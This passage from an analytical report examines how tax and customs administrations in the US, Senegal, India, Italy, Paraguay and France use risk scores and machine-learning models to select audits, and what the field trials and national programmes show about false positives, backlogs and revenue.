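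The National Taxpayer Advocate at the time wanted the rate calculated this way because it helps distinguish overly broad filters from a shortage of staff. If most flags are wrong, the filters are too broad, but the harm is limited when staff clear the errors within days. If legitimate returns wait for months, the agency may also have too few staff. From January to September 2018, 63,637 people went to the Advocate's office about refunds held for wage checks, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

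There is no agreed standard for an acceptable error rate. The IRS set a target of 49% for its identity-theft filters in 2017, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Fraud Detection* responded that a goal of nearly 50% "lacks ambition". About a year later, the Advocate said a rate of around 50% was generally accepted in government and business. The right rate surely depends on how long a wrong flag delays a refund.

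The number of returns stopped by the identity-theft filters rose again, from more than 2.1 million in the 2025 filing season (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2025) to 2.6 million in the 2026 season. The other fraud filters stopped 896,000 in 2026. Most suspended returns did not lead to long delays, but about 1.1 million people received their refunds late, after an average wait of about five and a half weeks. That count includes delays from every cause, including arithmetic errors, but covers only returns filed through April. For 2025, RegFollower reports 3.6 million late refunds, with average waits of seven weeks for electronic returns and 14 weeks for paper returns.

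TIGTA found that the IRS posted returns an average of 13 days after taxpayers proved their identity. It didn't measure how long taxpayers took to do that, so the average leaves out any time they spent trying to reach the IRS. IRS managers say most people verify online, but in the 2026 season the phone line for these cases received 2.4 million calls and employees answered 19% of them.

The IRS has a reasonable defence of its broad filters. If a criminal's return gets through, the real taxpayer's case takes about 18 months to resolve according to the IRS, or about 20 according to the Advocate. An honest person would much rather answer a letter than go through that. But the strength of this defence depends on how many letters it takes to prevent one theft. In 2024 the filters flagged 13 legitimate returns for each theft the IRS had confirmed by December.

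### After an audit that finds nothing

Beer, Erard and their co-authors reported in an earlier study that audits can reduce later compliance when they lead to no extra tax. They used records of about 7,500 self-employed Americans, some of whom the IRS had audited because they seemed risky and some of whom it had not audited. In the year after an audit, people who owed no extra tax reported about 15% less taxable income than they otherwise would have, while those who did owe extra tax reported about 64% more.

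One explanation is that honest taxpayers who have spent weeks proving their honesty may resent it and be less scrupulous next time. Another is the "bomb-crater effect", known from laboratory experiments, in which people assume that they won't be audited twice in a row. But some taxpayers in the group were probably evaders whom the inspectors missed, and an audit that finds nothing may teach them that the IRS can't detect their scheme.

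Unusual years could produce the same pattern without anyone's behaviour changing. If a score flags a photographer because of one exceptionally good year, her income will probably fall the next year whether or not the IRS audits her. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing audited taxpayers with similar unaudited ones, but they can match people only on what the records contain.

Random selection removes much of this difficulty. In 2013 the Norwegian Tax Administration randomly selected 15,000 of about 310,000 taxpayers who had claimed relatively large deductions and audited them by correspondence, without penalties. Hebous and co-authors, cited by Beer and colleagues, studied these taxpayers' later returns. People whose deductions the inspectors had corrected complied better afterwards, and those whose claims were in order showed no comparable decline.

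The two results may differ because the taxpayers had different opportunities to evade. A self-employed American can leave cash off the next return, while a Norwegian employee whose wages the employer reports can adjust little except deductions. It is also easier to check a deduction against a receipt than to find unreported cash, so the Norwegians who passed their audits were probably more honest as a group than the Americans who passed theirs. If so, the American decline could come largely from evaders whom the audits missed. The evidence doesn't establish that a wrongful audit makes honest people start cheating.

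A newer study by the American team covers about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers for tax year 2014. Over 3,000 had a face-to-face audit and almost 14,000 had a letter audit. The researchers weighted the unaudited taxpayers to resemble the audited ones on more than 200 characteristics, including the IRS's own risk score, and compared changes in the tax each group reported. They sorted the audits by type and timing instead of by result.

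Face-to-face audits that began before the taxpayer filed the next return raised reported tax by 42% over the following two years. Letter audits that began equally early lowered reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, a total of $198, which adds about a third to the audit's $564 cost. Letter audits that began after the next return raised reported tax by 26%, or $1,294, in the first year. The researchers found a similar pattern for 2010 to 2013 and can't fully explain it. They ruled out differences in the issues that early and late audits examined, and suspect the cause is psychological.

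About half of all letter audits begin early, so this is a real cost for any administration that automates its letters. The decline was mainly among people with no taxable income and those with more than $70,000.

Guyton, Leibel and colleagues found that after a letter audit of an EITC claim, other taxpayers were more likely to claim the children on the audited return. If a father wrongly claims his son and the boy's grandmother correctly claims him after the audit, the government still pays the credit, so the audit saves less than the recorded amount.

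### When flags arrive faster than inspectors can check them

Suppose an office receives 500 flags a month and can finish 400 checks. Its backlog grows by 100 cases a month. After two years it has 2,400 cases waiting, or six months of work. If it takes cases in order, a new one waits that long before anybody opens it.

The law limits how long a flagged case can wait. The IRS generally has three years from filing to assess more tax, though it has longer if the taxpayer leaves out a large share of income, and there is no limit for fraud. If flags reach the office ten months after filing and a check takes eight months, a case can wait up to 18 months. At 400 checks a month, the wait reaches that limit after six years. If the office loses a third of its inspectors, as the IRS did with its revenue agents, the wait reaches the limit after 21 months. After that, if inspectors take cases in order,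 the deadline for each one passes before they can finish it.

An office in this position can ask taxpayers to agree to more time, rush the checks or abandon the oldest cases. It would usually do better to discard its weakest flags on the day they arrive, because a flag that nobody will check is useless to the administration and harms the taxpayer if it holds up a refund.

Queues form even when an office can handle more cases than arrive on average, because cases come in bursts and some take far longer than others. In the simplest textbook model, with one inspector, random arrivals and random durations, the average number of cases in the office is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the inspector is busy. The average is four cases when the inspector is busy 80% of the time, and 19 at 95%. Keeping waits short requires some idle time, which can look like waste when budgets are being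 cut.

The IRS faces this choice in staffing its telephones. The same employees answer calls and process letters, and they spent up to 34% of their time waiting for calls when the agency aimed for the best phone service. In the 2023 filing season they waited nearly 1.3 million hours, enough to close more than 1.5 million paper cases, by the Taxpayer Advocate Service's calculation. For 2026 the IRS moved staff from phones to paper, which cleared letters sooner but left more callers without an answer.

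TIGTA reports that the backlog in key return-processing programmes grew from 1.5 million to 2 million between December 2024 and December 2025, and attributes the growth to staff cuts and a government shutdown. From January to September, regular working hours fell by about 14% compared with a year earlier, and a 12% rise in overtime replaced only a small part of the lost hours. These figures cover return processing, so the audit backlog may have changed differently.

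Delay can also leave a taxpayer with less time to sue. A taxpayer generally has two years to sue after the IRS denies a refund claim, and an appeal within the agency doesn't pause that period. The average appeal takes nearly a year. The IRS can agree to an extension, but many taxpayers and even some IRS employees don't know this. Once the two years have passed, the law bars the agency from paying the refund, even if the claim was valid.

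## Trials of algorithms in the field

Testing whether a score helps an administration that is short of inspectors requires a field trial, because old audit files are not enough. In such a trial, inspectors work on cases that an algorithm picked, and researchers compare the results with what inspectors achieve without it. Researchers have done this with business taxes in Senegal and India, and the algorithm did not clearly help in either country. The figures from Italy and Paraguay are much better, but the Italian ones come from a simulation and the Paraguayan ones may too.

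### Senegal: half the audits each

Until 2017, inspectors in Senegal chose every firm they audited. They had no formula, but followed rules of thumb such as avoiding small firms and firms they had audited recently. This let them act on information that no database contains, such as that a restaurant declaring almost no sales is full every night. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) write in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the registration of their trial, that inspectors' private information could be valuable but that relying on it makes room for discrimination.

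From 2018, the tax administration used a risk score to select about half of the yearly audit programme in the participating tax centres. The firms selected for the 2019 programme accounted for 24% of those centres' corporate tax revenue.

The score in *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) includes indicators of contradictions between a firm's returns and outside records, including customs data and government payments to contractors. For example, if customs recorded imports of 160 million CFA francs and the firm declared 100 million, the gap would raise the firm's score. Other indicators show whether the firm is an outlier among similar firms. The researchers then ranked firms within comparable groups. They preferred an explicit formula to machine learning, partly so that inspectors could understand it and partly because they had few past audit results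 to train a model on.

Senegal has two main types of audit. In a desk audit, one inspector reviews a firm's returns from the office. In a full audit, a team visits the premises and can request information for up to 12 months. Each tax unit chose half of its full audits, and the other half were selected by score. For desk audits, each inspector chose 45% of her cases, another 45% were selected by score, and the last 10% were drawn at random.

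The mix was a little different in the first year, when 52 inspectors in seven tax centres took part. EDI (2018), a research programme on economic development and institutions, gives these figures for desk audits:

| Who chose the firm | Desk audits | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm only | 284 | 95 |
| Inspectors only | 263 | 33 |
| Algorithm and inspectors | 33 | 87 |
| Random draw | 199 | 25 |

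The algorithm's choices have high scores by design. Surprisingly, the inspectors' choices scored only a little above firms drawn at random. The algorithm chose only 33 of the 296 firms that the inspectors chose. The inspectors were either choosing badly or using information that the formula left out.

Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit chosen by the algorithm than one chosen by inspectors. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

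An earlier version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) gave the two figures as 18 points and 89%. The World Bank now lists the working paper under the same number with the new figures, so it seems to have replaced the text without issuing a new paper. The paper's replication instructions don't explain the change. Since the completion figure barely moved, the revision probably concerns how the researchers measured or averaged the evasion. Audit results usually include many zeros and a few very large sums, and how researchers treat either can shift an average considerably. The inspectors do better in both versions, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of their lead.

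### Why the inspectors did better

The algorithm's unfinished audits account for some of the gap, though probably not all. Suppose inspectors complete 80 of every 100 audits they choose themselves and 63 of every 100 the algorithm chooses. If each completed audit finds the same amount, the algorithm's selections bring in 21% less. The same 17-point difference in completion could explain a 47% gap only if inspectors completed just over a third of the audits they chose. If the 47% figure covers only completed audits, the unfinished ones explain none of the gap.

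Firm size may explain more of the difference in money found. In the 2022 version of the study, the firms that inspectors chose reported 50% to 80% more revenue than those the algorithm chose, and audits uncovered similar rates of evasion in both groups. On those figures, the algorithm's audits would find 33% to 44% less money even if both methods were equally good at spotting evaders. However, the 2022 paper is inconsistent about whether the inspectors' cases brought in more money. Its summary says they led to larger fines, but its introduction calls the difference in payments statistically insignificant.

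A score that ranks firms against their peers can easily favour a small firm with a glaring discrepancy over a large firm with a modest one. This is the weakness of ranking by the chance of non-compliance when the administration wants revenue. Including turnover in the ranking would be a fairly easy fix.

The inspectors also carried out the audits, which complicates the comparison. Their pay and career prospects did not depend on how they treated the algorithm's cases, and the researchers acknowledge that inspectors could put more effort into the cases they had chosen themselves, although managers pressed them to treat both alike. In the 2022 results, audits that had been started were five percentage points less likely to uncover evasion if the algorithm had selected them. This is the trial's closest comparison of false positives, but inspectors can also find nothing at a dishonest firm because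 they put too little effort into the audit.

Brockmeyer and colleagues attribute their results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The 2022 paper supports the last explanation well. Outside records existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. Audits selected by the score were more likely than those selected by inspectors to uncover evasion when these records existed, but less likely when they were missing. A tax administration could reasonably use the score for importers and government contractors and leave other firms to inspectors.

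The researchers also tested whether machine learning would have done better. They found that a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, would have raised detected evasion only moderately. This suggests that the simple formula was not the main problem. But the test relied on fairly few audit results, and a model trained on more might do better.

In a randomized part of the trial, inspectors on some desk audits received a summary of the firm's main risks along with the detailed outside data. The summaries did not significantly increase the tax found, but they made inspectors more likely to start the audit. Some of the algorithm's cases may therefore have gone unaudited because nobody had told the inspector what was suspicious about them.

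The researchers also surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of which had recently faced an audit. The International Growth Centre reports that firms rated audits selected by the algorithm less positively than those selected by inspectors. This could be because honest firms resented being audited or because inspectors handled the algorithm's cases carelessly.

### India: accurate flags, few extra results

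The Indian trial grew out of the classifier for shell companies in Delhi. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) cites press estimates that such firms cost the territory about $300 million a year.

In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (2024), Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues trained a model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state and used its predictions to send inspectors to suspicious firms. They also left a randomly selected group of firms uninspected. The state is probably Punjab, since ICTD's *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data* describes a plan to build such a tool with the tax authorities there, although Mittra and colleagues place the study in Delhi.

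Inspectors who visited the firms the model flagged confirmed that it could accurately identify firms that did not exist. However, the inspections did not significantly increase either the number of fraudulent registrations that officials cancelled or the tax they recovered.

A random comparison group shows how many cancellations the inspections add. In an invented example, a model flags 200 firms, and the department inspects 100 of them, chosen by lot. Inspectors find that 70 of the 100 don't exist, so the precision is 70%. A year later, the department has cancelled 60 registrations in the inspected group and, through its ordinary work, 55 in the uninspected group. The 100 visits have therefore produced only five additional cancellations, despite the model's precision. Without the comparison group, the department would probably credit the model with all 60.

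IGC's *How can AI help detect non-compliance and improve tax enforcement?* is more positive, reporting that tools of this kind raised Indian auditors' hit rate by 15 percentage points. That could well be true without contradicting the trial, because a hit rate measures how often flags are right, not how much effect they have.

Barwahwala and her co-authors attribute the disappointing result to selection bias and to friction between the model and the department's existing systems. The bias probably comes from how the department found shell companies. According to ICTD, officials documented them through physical inspections, which they could carry out only sporadically, and identified evaders by reviewing the available information by hand. A model trained on such records learns to recognise the shells that officials already tend to catch, many of which the department might have cancelled anyway.

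A related difficulty, according to the International Growth Centre, is that the models learned from proxies that imperfectly match the violations on which officials can legally act. For instance, an inspector who finds nobody at a firm's registered address has good evidence that the firm is a shell, but the firm may have moved without updating its registration, so the department may need more proof before cancelling the registration.

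Mittra and colleagues report that limited resources and institutional obstacles kept audit teams from acting effectively on the new information from the model. A flag reduces the time needed to find a suspicious firm, but officials still have to visit it, prepare the case and cancel the registration. If these later steps were already the bottleneck, better flags would only add to the backlog of cases.

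Recovering the money is harder still, because a shell company usually has no assets to seize. The tax has to come from the real businesses that used its invoices. Ecuador's tax authority identified the clients of fake suppliers and pursued them directly. Within three months they had paid $20.6 million in back taxes, an increase of 81%, according to the International Growth Centre. These businesses could be traced and had money to pay, which may explain much of the difference from India.

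The inspections in India may still have had a modest effect, because a real difference can be statistically insignificant, especially in a small sample. The result also comes from one state and reflects one department's procedures. A department that quickly cancelled the registration of every confirmed shell firm might have obtained a different result from the same model.

### Italy: replacing the least productive audits

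Battaglini and colleagues estimate that Italy could raise detected evasion by 38% if it replaced the least productive 10% of its audits with the same number of cases chosen by a model. The estimate depends on what inspectors would have found if they had audited people they passed over. This is normally unknown because audit results exist only for people who were audited, a problem called selective labels.

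Inspectors sometimes audit a tax return that they had left alone at first, and the evasion they find is roughly what an earlier audit would have found. The researchers can therefore identify which of these returns a model would have chosen at the outset and compare the evasion eventually found in them with the results of the weakest original audits.

A 38% gain from changing a tenth of the audits is very large. Suppose 1,000 audits find €10 million, or €10,000 each on average. To raise the total by €3.8 million, the 100 replacement audits must find an average of €38,000 more than the audits they replace. Even if the replaced audits found nothing, the audits chosen by the model must find nearly four times as much as the average existing audit. This is possible because evasion is so unevenly distributed.

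Italian inspectors did not work from the model's list, although the International Growth Centre writes that the replacement "raised" detected evasion, which could give that impression. The gain comes from a simulation that leaves out several factors that could reduce it in practice.

The later audits are not a random sample of the returns that inspectors first passed over. Inspectors may have gone back to some returns because of new evidence, such as a tip-off or a suspicious bank transfer. If so, those returns would contain more evasion than others with the same model inputs, and the estimate would be too high.

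An administration would also have to decide which audits to drop before seeing their results, when the least productive tenth is harder to identify. Some audits that look unpromising will be valuable, and dropping them would reduce the gain.

Finally, the simulation assumes that inspectors carry out the audits the model selects as readily as those they choose themselves. If the replaced audits had found almost nothing and inspectors did not audit a sixth of the model's cases, the gain would fall from 38% to about 32%. It would fall further if they also audited the rest less thoroughly, as they may have done in Senegal.

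### Paraguay: fewer inspections at the border

Customs officers face the same problem as tax inspectors, since they can open only some shipments. In Paraguay, researchers designed a risk score to concentrate inspections on fewer, riskier shipments. The International Growth Centre reports that the share of inspections that found fraud rose from 18% to 73%, while the number of full inspections fell by around 70%.

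For every 1,000 inspections under the old system, these percentages imply the following:

| | Old system | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Full inspections | 1,000 | 300 |
| Inspections that find fraud | 180 | 219 |
| Inspections that find none | 820 | 81 |

Customs would find about a fifth more fraud and carry out 90% fewer fruitless inspections. This is by far the largest reduction in false positives discussed here, so it is very important to know whether it was achieved at a real border.

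The figures are more likely to come from tests on past records than from the finished trial, though the published accounts don't confirm this. IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning* describes a randomised trial due to run from February 2025 to the end of September 2026, but gives no results. IGC elsewhere calls the study ongoing, and Mittra and colleagues describe it as research that "is exploring" what machine learning can do. Citing the figures as a proven gain from live use would therefore be a mistake.

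If the score had only removed fruitless inspections from the old list, it could not have found more than the 180 frauds already on it. To reach 219, it would also have had to select fraudulent shipments that customs had let through without a full inspection. In a simulation, nobody would have opened those shipments, so the researchers would have had to estimate what was inside. The percentages may also describe different sets of shipments, in which case they can't be combined this way.

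Past inspection records can be unreliable. In *Patronage Hierarchies, Corruption, and Tax Collection*, Duarte, who is also one of the researchers on the trial, studied about 300,000 shipments that Paraguayan customs had inspected. When both the inspector and the port administrator seemed to owe their jobs to political connections, inspectors detected less fraud and more often missed fraud that audits by headquarters later found. They also departed more often from the rule that assigns inspectors to shipments at random. Shipments handled by such pairs produced around 11% less tax revenue.

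A model trained on those inspectors' reports could underestimate fraud at their ports. The audits by headquarters partly address this by checking some of the shipments again. Corrupt or careless inspectors would also cause problems once the score was in use. If the score correctly flags a container of undeclared phones and the inspector clears it, customs records a false positive and the fraud succeeds. Duarte found that these pairs detected even less fraud when their ports were busy, possibly because a heavy workload makes it easier to hide a lack of effort. A score that cuts inspections by 70% would make that somewhat harder to hide.

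### Data, local knowledge and follow-through

The four studies measure different outcomes, so ranking the algorithms by their percentages would make little sense. Comparing the studies' working conditions is more informative.

Independent records seem to matter more than a sophisticated model. In Senegal, a simple formula outperformed inspectors at finding evasion where it could compare a firm's return with outside data. The random forest, a more flexible model, was expected to bring only a moderate improvement. Customs has an advantage because every shipment comes with a declaration that an inspector can compare with the goods. Inspectors learn the result when they open the container, whereas a full audit in Senegal can take a year. Customs can therefore collect many more results to learn from, provided its inspectors report honestly.

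An inspector who has dealt with the same firms for years may know which owner has just bought a second warehouse, but officials don't have such private knowledge for every tax, even within one country. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) attribute gaps in performance on Senegal's property tax to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers. They consider algorithms a promising way to expand the tax base. For a given tax bill, taxpayers were indifferent to whether an algorithm had made the decision, unlike the Senegalese firms that rated algorithm-selected audits less positively.

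This difference is plausible. An official assessing property may face thousands of buildings he has never entered, and a model can apply the same measurements to all of them. Choosing firms to audit also requires guessing what the owner is hiding and whether an inspector could prove it, and experience probably helps more with those guesses.

Follow-through failed at different points in the two live trials. In Senegal, inspectors often didn't begin the audits the algorithm had selected. In India, inspectors visited the flagged firms, but the visits led to few additional cancellations. An administration that tracked only how many flags its staff had checked would detect the problem in Senegal but not the one in India.

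Mittra and colleagues recommend placing a model's output in the software that officers already use, instead of sending it as a separate report. In Senegal, inspectors who received summaries of the reasons for a flag were more likely to act on it, which gives the recommendation some support. But the summaries did not raise the amount of tax found, and putting the output in officers' software would have done little for the Indian department if it lacked the staff to prepare cases after the visits.

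## What large programmes have yielded

The trials in Senegal and India compared the cases an algorithm chose with other cases. Tax administrations seldom make such comparisons in their national programmes, which involve far more taxpayers and money but leave records that are harder to interpret. In the United States, a model for large partnerships has so far led to almost no adjustments. In France, data mining now accounts for more than half of the audits in most categories but only about a sixth of the money.

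### From 282,884 partnerships to 82 audits

A partnership pays no tax on its income. Its partners, who may be people, companies or other partnerships, report its profits and losses on their own returns. The number of partnerships with assets of at least $10 million rose from 140,577 for tax year 2011 to 334,686 for 2023, while the share the IRS examined fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026). In September 2023 the IRS announced that AI would help it choose cases better and avoid "needless 'no-change' audits".

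The model relies heavily on specialists. In a forerunner that began in 2018, they helped weight the risk factors, which the IRS combined to rate each return as high, medium or low risk. The IRS used that project to refine the Large Partnership Compliance programme, set up in 2021. In that programme, specialists identify risky domestic and international transactions, and data scientists build this knowledge into a machine learning model that helps staff compare the risk of each return. TIGTA obtained the list of factors but did not publish it.

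For tax year 2021, the IRS narrowed the returns down in these steps:

| Step | Returns |
|---|---|
| The model scores partnerships with assets over $10 million | 282,884 |
| It flags some of the largest | 1,617 |
| The IRS takes a selection across industries for staff to review | 150 |
| Staff choose returns to audit | 78 |
| The IRS adds partnerships involved in related transactions | 82 |

The 150 returns covered a range of industries, so they were probably not simply the 150 with the highest scores. Specialists then identified the risky areas in each case before an inspector received it. The IRS had found that some inspectors previously consulted specialists late or not at all. Because people made so many decisions in the process, a poor result can't be attributed to the model alone.

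The IRS ran the model only once, so it left out 2,204 qualifying returns filed after February 2023. That is only 0.8% of the total, but TIGTA warned that the gap could let large partnerships escape a layer of review. The IRS said it had too few staff to repeat the process. It also wanted to finish the reviews within 90 days, to leave inspectors enough time before the legal deadline for assessing more tax.

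### Thirty-three audits without a change

By 31 December 2025, 43 of the 82 audits were still in progress and three had no inspector yet. Of the 36 closed cases, 33 (92%) ended in no change. The other three were a mix of adjustments and cases that the IRS closed without an audit, but TIGTA withheld the number of each. If there was at least one of each, the IRS adjusted one or two returns, and the no-change rate among completed audits was 97% or 94% respectively.

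The final no-change rate will probably be lower, because the IRS selected these returns only in late 2023 and audits that find nothing tend to close first. If all 43 open audits end in adjustments, the rate will fall to 42%. If 47% of them end in no change, which is the rate recorded for all partnership audits for tax year 2021, the programme will finish at about 67%. For the programme to match that 47% overall, no more than four of the open audits can end in no change. It will therefore probably finish above 47%, though the largest partnerships may also be the hardest to audit.

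TIGTA concluded that the IRS may need to refine its selection models. Refining them would help if the 33 partnerships were compliant, but not if inspectors failed to trace income through several tiers of partnerships. A comparison group could help separate the two explanations. For instance, the IRS could have drawn another 40 returns at random from the 1,617 and given them to the same inspectors. If half of those audits had led to adjustments, the selection would look like the problem. If nearly all had also ended in no change, either the inspectors were missing a lot or large partnerships are more compliant than the IRS believes.

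The IRS agreed to run the selection process several times a year so that it covers returns filed late. TIGTA did not recommend in this report that the IRS find out why 33 audits changed nothing. The IRS had already accepted TIGTA's 2025 recommendation to refine its models with audit results, though subject to staffing constraints.

Even with so few adjustments, the programme may not lose money. A 2024 study in which the IRS took part found that audits of complex partnerships bring in $20 for every dollar spent, with average adjustments eight times those in audits of large corporations. If about 53% of the audits in that study led to adjustments, a programme with equally large adjustments in 3% to 6% of its audits would bring in roughly $1 to $2 per dollar. The early results are therefore close to break-even, if the one or two adjustments were of ordinary size.

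### The 483 letters

The IRS also tried a cheaper way to check partnerships. A balance sheet lists what a business owns and owes, and its totals at the end of one year should match those at the start of the next. If they don't, the partnership has to attach an explanation. In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships that had an unexplained discrepancy and gave them 30 days to explain it, correct it or ask for 15 more days.

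| Outcome | Partnerships |
|---|---|
| No reply | 163 |
| Reply rejected | 182 |
| Reply accepted | 138 |

A mismatch may be a clerical error that doesn't affect anyone's tax, so the 345 partnerships that didn't reply or had their reply rejected can't all be counted as evaders. Some surely merited an audit, but in April 2024 the IRS decided not to audit any of the 483 flagged partnerships over these discrepancies, so nobody knows how many of the discrepancies reflected unpaid tax.

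The IRS had taken too long to review the replies. Two inspectors were supposed to review each reply independently and at the same time, but because the IRS was short of staff, the second started only after the first had finished. The three-year deadline for assessing more tax was approaching, and the division for large businesses usually doesn't open an audit with less than 12 months left.

Most of these returns covered 2021. A partnership whose year ended in December had to file by 15 March 2022, or by 15 September with an extension. Under the 12-month rule, the IRS had to open audits of returns filed on those dates by 15 March and 15 September 2024 respectively. When it gave up in April 2024, it still had about five months to open audits of the latest filers. For those partnerships, the shortage of inspectors probably mattered more than the deadline. TIGTA reports that the IRS needed its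 staff for higher-priority work, including the Large Partnership Compliance programme.

TIGTA called the outcome unfair because some partnerships had spent time and money on replies while others ignored the letter without consequence. The IRS agreed to remove duplicate steps from future letter campaigns and to allow enough time for audits. As of December 2025, it still planned to review its lessons from the letters but did not consider this a priority.

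All this happened before the job cuts of 2025. The IRS had planned to raise the audit rate for large partnerships to 1% for tax year 2026, or about 4,700 audits based on its forecast of filings. The unit responsible had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than 200 by the end of the year, nearly half of them revenue agents. Managers now say they will have to reconsider the goal.

### Half the audits, a sixth of the money

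The French tax administration, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), has a central unit of about 30 people that looks for anomalies in tax data. The unit combines rules written by tax specialists, supervised models, outlier detection and maps of links between taxpayers. The DGFiP calls all of this data mining or AI.

Every quarter the unit sends local offices lists of suspect cases, each covering one type of anomaly. One list might contain house sales at prices far below what a model predicts from the home's size and location. Local staff compare the cases with what they know and decide which to audit. According to the DGFiP, centralising this work freed 500 posts for other tasks.

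The table combines data from two reports for the National Assembly's finance committee, Leduc's *Rapport d'information sur l'usage des nouvelles technologies dans le contrôle fiscal* (2024) and Feld's *Rapport d'information sur les moyens de la direction générale des finances publiques* (2026), and from the DGFiP's *Bilan du contrôle fiscal* (2026). The last column gives the money from data-mining audits as a percentage of all tax and penalties from audits.

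| Year | Share of business audits | Share of audits of individuals | Tax and penalties from data-mining audits | Share of all tax and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6% | – | €0.14bn | 1% |
| 2018 | 14% | – | €0.36bn | 2% |
| 2019 | 22% | – | €0.69bn | 6% |
| 2020 | 32% | – | €0.66bn | 8% |
| 2021 | 45% | – | €1.23bn | 9% |
| 2022 | 52% | 33% | €2.06bn | 14% |
| 2023 | 56% | 40% | €2.07bn | 14% |
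| 2024 | 56% | 53% | €2.5bn | 15% |
| 2025 | 57% | 63% | €2.8bn | 16% |

The official figures for data mining's share of audits don't all agree. Leduc gives 33% instead of 40% for individuals in 2023. For 2025, the DGFiP's document gives 57% and 63% in the minister's foreword but 52% and 54.6% later in the document. The lower pair covers audits that local and specialised offices closed during the year, while the higher pair seems to cover audits they planned. Closed audits are the better figure to compare with revenue, but on either count data mining accounts for over half of the audits and about a sixth of the revenue.

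The €2.8 billion is the amount the DGFiP formally demanded, although the minister's foreword describes it as money recovered. Some taxpayers won't pay. For all audits together, the DGFiP demanded €17.1 billion in 2025 and collected €11.4 billion.

In *La lutte contre la fraude fiscale* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, calculates that the average data-mining audit brought in €3,473 in 2023, compared with €16,676 for an audit planned by inspectors. Part of this gap comes from how the DGFiP counts audits. The directorate that audits the largest companies doesn't use data-mining lists, and excluding it lowers the average for inspector-planned audits to €13,056. A case also counts as data mining only if no inspector had already opened it, which excludes some cases that both the algorithm and an inspector had flagged. The remaining cases are mostly desk audits of a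 single item, which can be expected to bring in less.

### How often the French lists are right

The DGFiP began to evaluate its lists in 2023. For income tax, 65% of the flagged cases led to an adjustment. The rate reached 80% for lists about tax reductions and credits, and 93% for a list about errors in carrying forward one relief for landlords, where a computer can check the figures almost mechanically. Lists about inheritance and gifts did less well. One of them flags estates for which nobody has filed a return, but the algorithm had no data on which couples had a marriage contract that leaves everything to the surviving spouse, in which case no tax is due.

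These rates may slightly overstate how well the automated selection works, since local staff remove some weak cases before anyone opens an audit. The DGFiP has published no such rates for business taxes, where it relies on the lists most, and according to the Cour des comptes it has not evaluated those lists. Thomas Cazenave, then a minister at the finance ministry, had nevertheless told the National Assembly in June 2024 that early results were clearly better for businesses than for individuals.

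The DGFiP's computer systems make it hard to count false positives. One system records the amounts adjusted but not how many audits found the return in order. Another depends on officials typing in the reason for each adjustment afterwards, and between 5% and 10% of audits have no reason code. A replacement that follows each case from flag to payment began entering service in late 2025, about three years late, and its expected cost has risen from €36 million to €123.5 million.

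Results from five remote centres better show what the lists achieve on simple cases. Their staff audit individuals anywhere in France, using information from the algorithms. In 2025 they closed 29,704 cases, of which about 77% seem to have led to extra tax. The extra tax totalled €84.5 million, or about €2,800 per closed case. On those figures, nearly 7,000 people were audited with no change to their tax.

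### The unions' case and the ministry's answer

French tax unions told Feld that managers in many offices still press staff to use the data-mining lists, even though the 50% target for 2027 has already been passed. The CGT union has also complained that the system leaves too little freedom to the official at the end of the chain. Another union, Solidaires Finances Publiques, surveyed 7,800 staff and found that 85% were dissatisfied with the use of AI in 2023. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer, but the result is hard to dismiss entirely.

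The unions also fear for jobs. The number of tax audit staff fell by 19% between 2015 and 2024, and Feld argues that the administration justified cuts with exaggerated forecasts of what AI would save. She wants a cap of 50% on audits selected by data mining and 2,000 more audit posts by 2029.

In a reply that Leduc reproduces, Cazenave said that data mining finds small inconsistencies while expert inspectors take on sophisticated schemes with a lot of money at stake, so it is natural that half the audits bring in a small part of the revenue. He added that an official always decides whether to audit. The DGFiP told Feld that it now treats 50% as an indicator, not a target, and that it wants to keep a balance between the lists and inspectors' own initiative.

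This division of labour makes sense if the easy cases free up time for hard ones. The evidence for that is mixed. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of full audits of company accounts fell by 18.6%, and the most thorough audits of individuals fell by 22.1%, but revenue from audits on taxpayers' premises rose by €0.9 billion, or 11.5%. Inspectors may have had more time for important cases, or the DGFiP may have dropped its least productive audits as staff left.

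The two sides also disagree about the overall trend. Feld points out that total audit results, which include refunds the DGFiP refused to pay, fell from €21.2 billion in 2015 to €20.1 billion in 2024, while tax receipts rose by 44%. Amélie Verdier, the head of the DGFiP, replied in a July 2026 hearing that the early figures included an exceptional amnesty for undeclared foreign assets, and that audit revenue need not rise in step with tax receipts if more people declare correctly. The exchange is in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 129* (2026). Excluding the amnesty, results rose by about 8%, well below inflation of almost 20%. Neither calculation isolates the effect of data mining, because nobody knows what the remaining inspectors would have found without it.

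### The missing hours

The DGFiP doesn't record how long staff spend on data-mining cases compared with others, so nobody can calculate their yield per hour. Based on average yields excluding the largest companies, a data-mining audit brings in more per hour if it takes less than about 27% as long as an ordinary one. For example, if an ordinary audit takes 20 hours, it brings in about €650 an hour. A data-mining audit would bring in about €1,160 an hour if it took three hours, but only €430 if it took eight. The Cour des comptes thinks data-mining cases are probably quick, but says this remains unproven.

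Even if the hours were known, comparing averages would not show how much the lists add, because inspectors might have found some of the same cases anyway, as they apparently did with shell companies in India. To measure this, the DGFiP could withhold the lists from randomly chosen offices for a year and compare their total revenue, hours and no-change audits with those of the other offices. With better records, it could also check whether the offices with lists lost revenue on the cases they no longer had time for.

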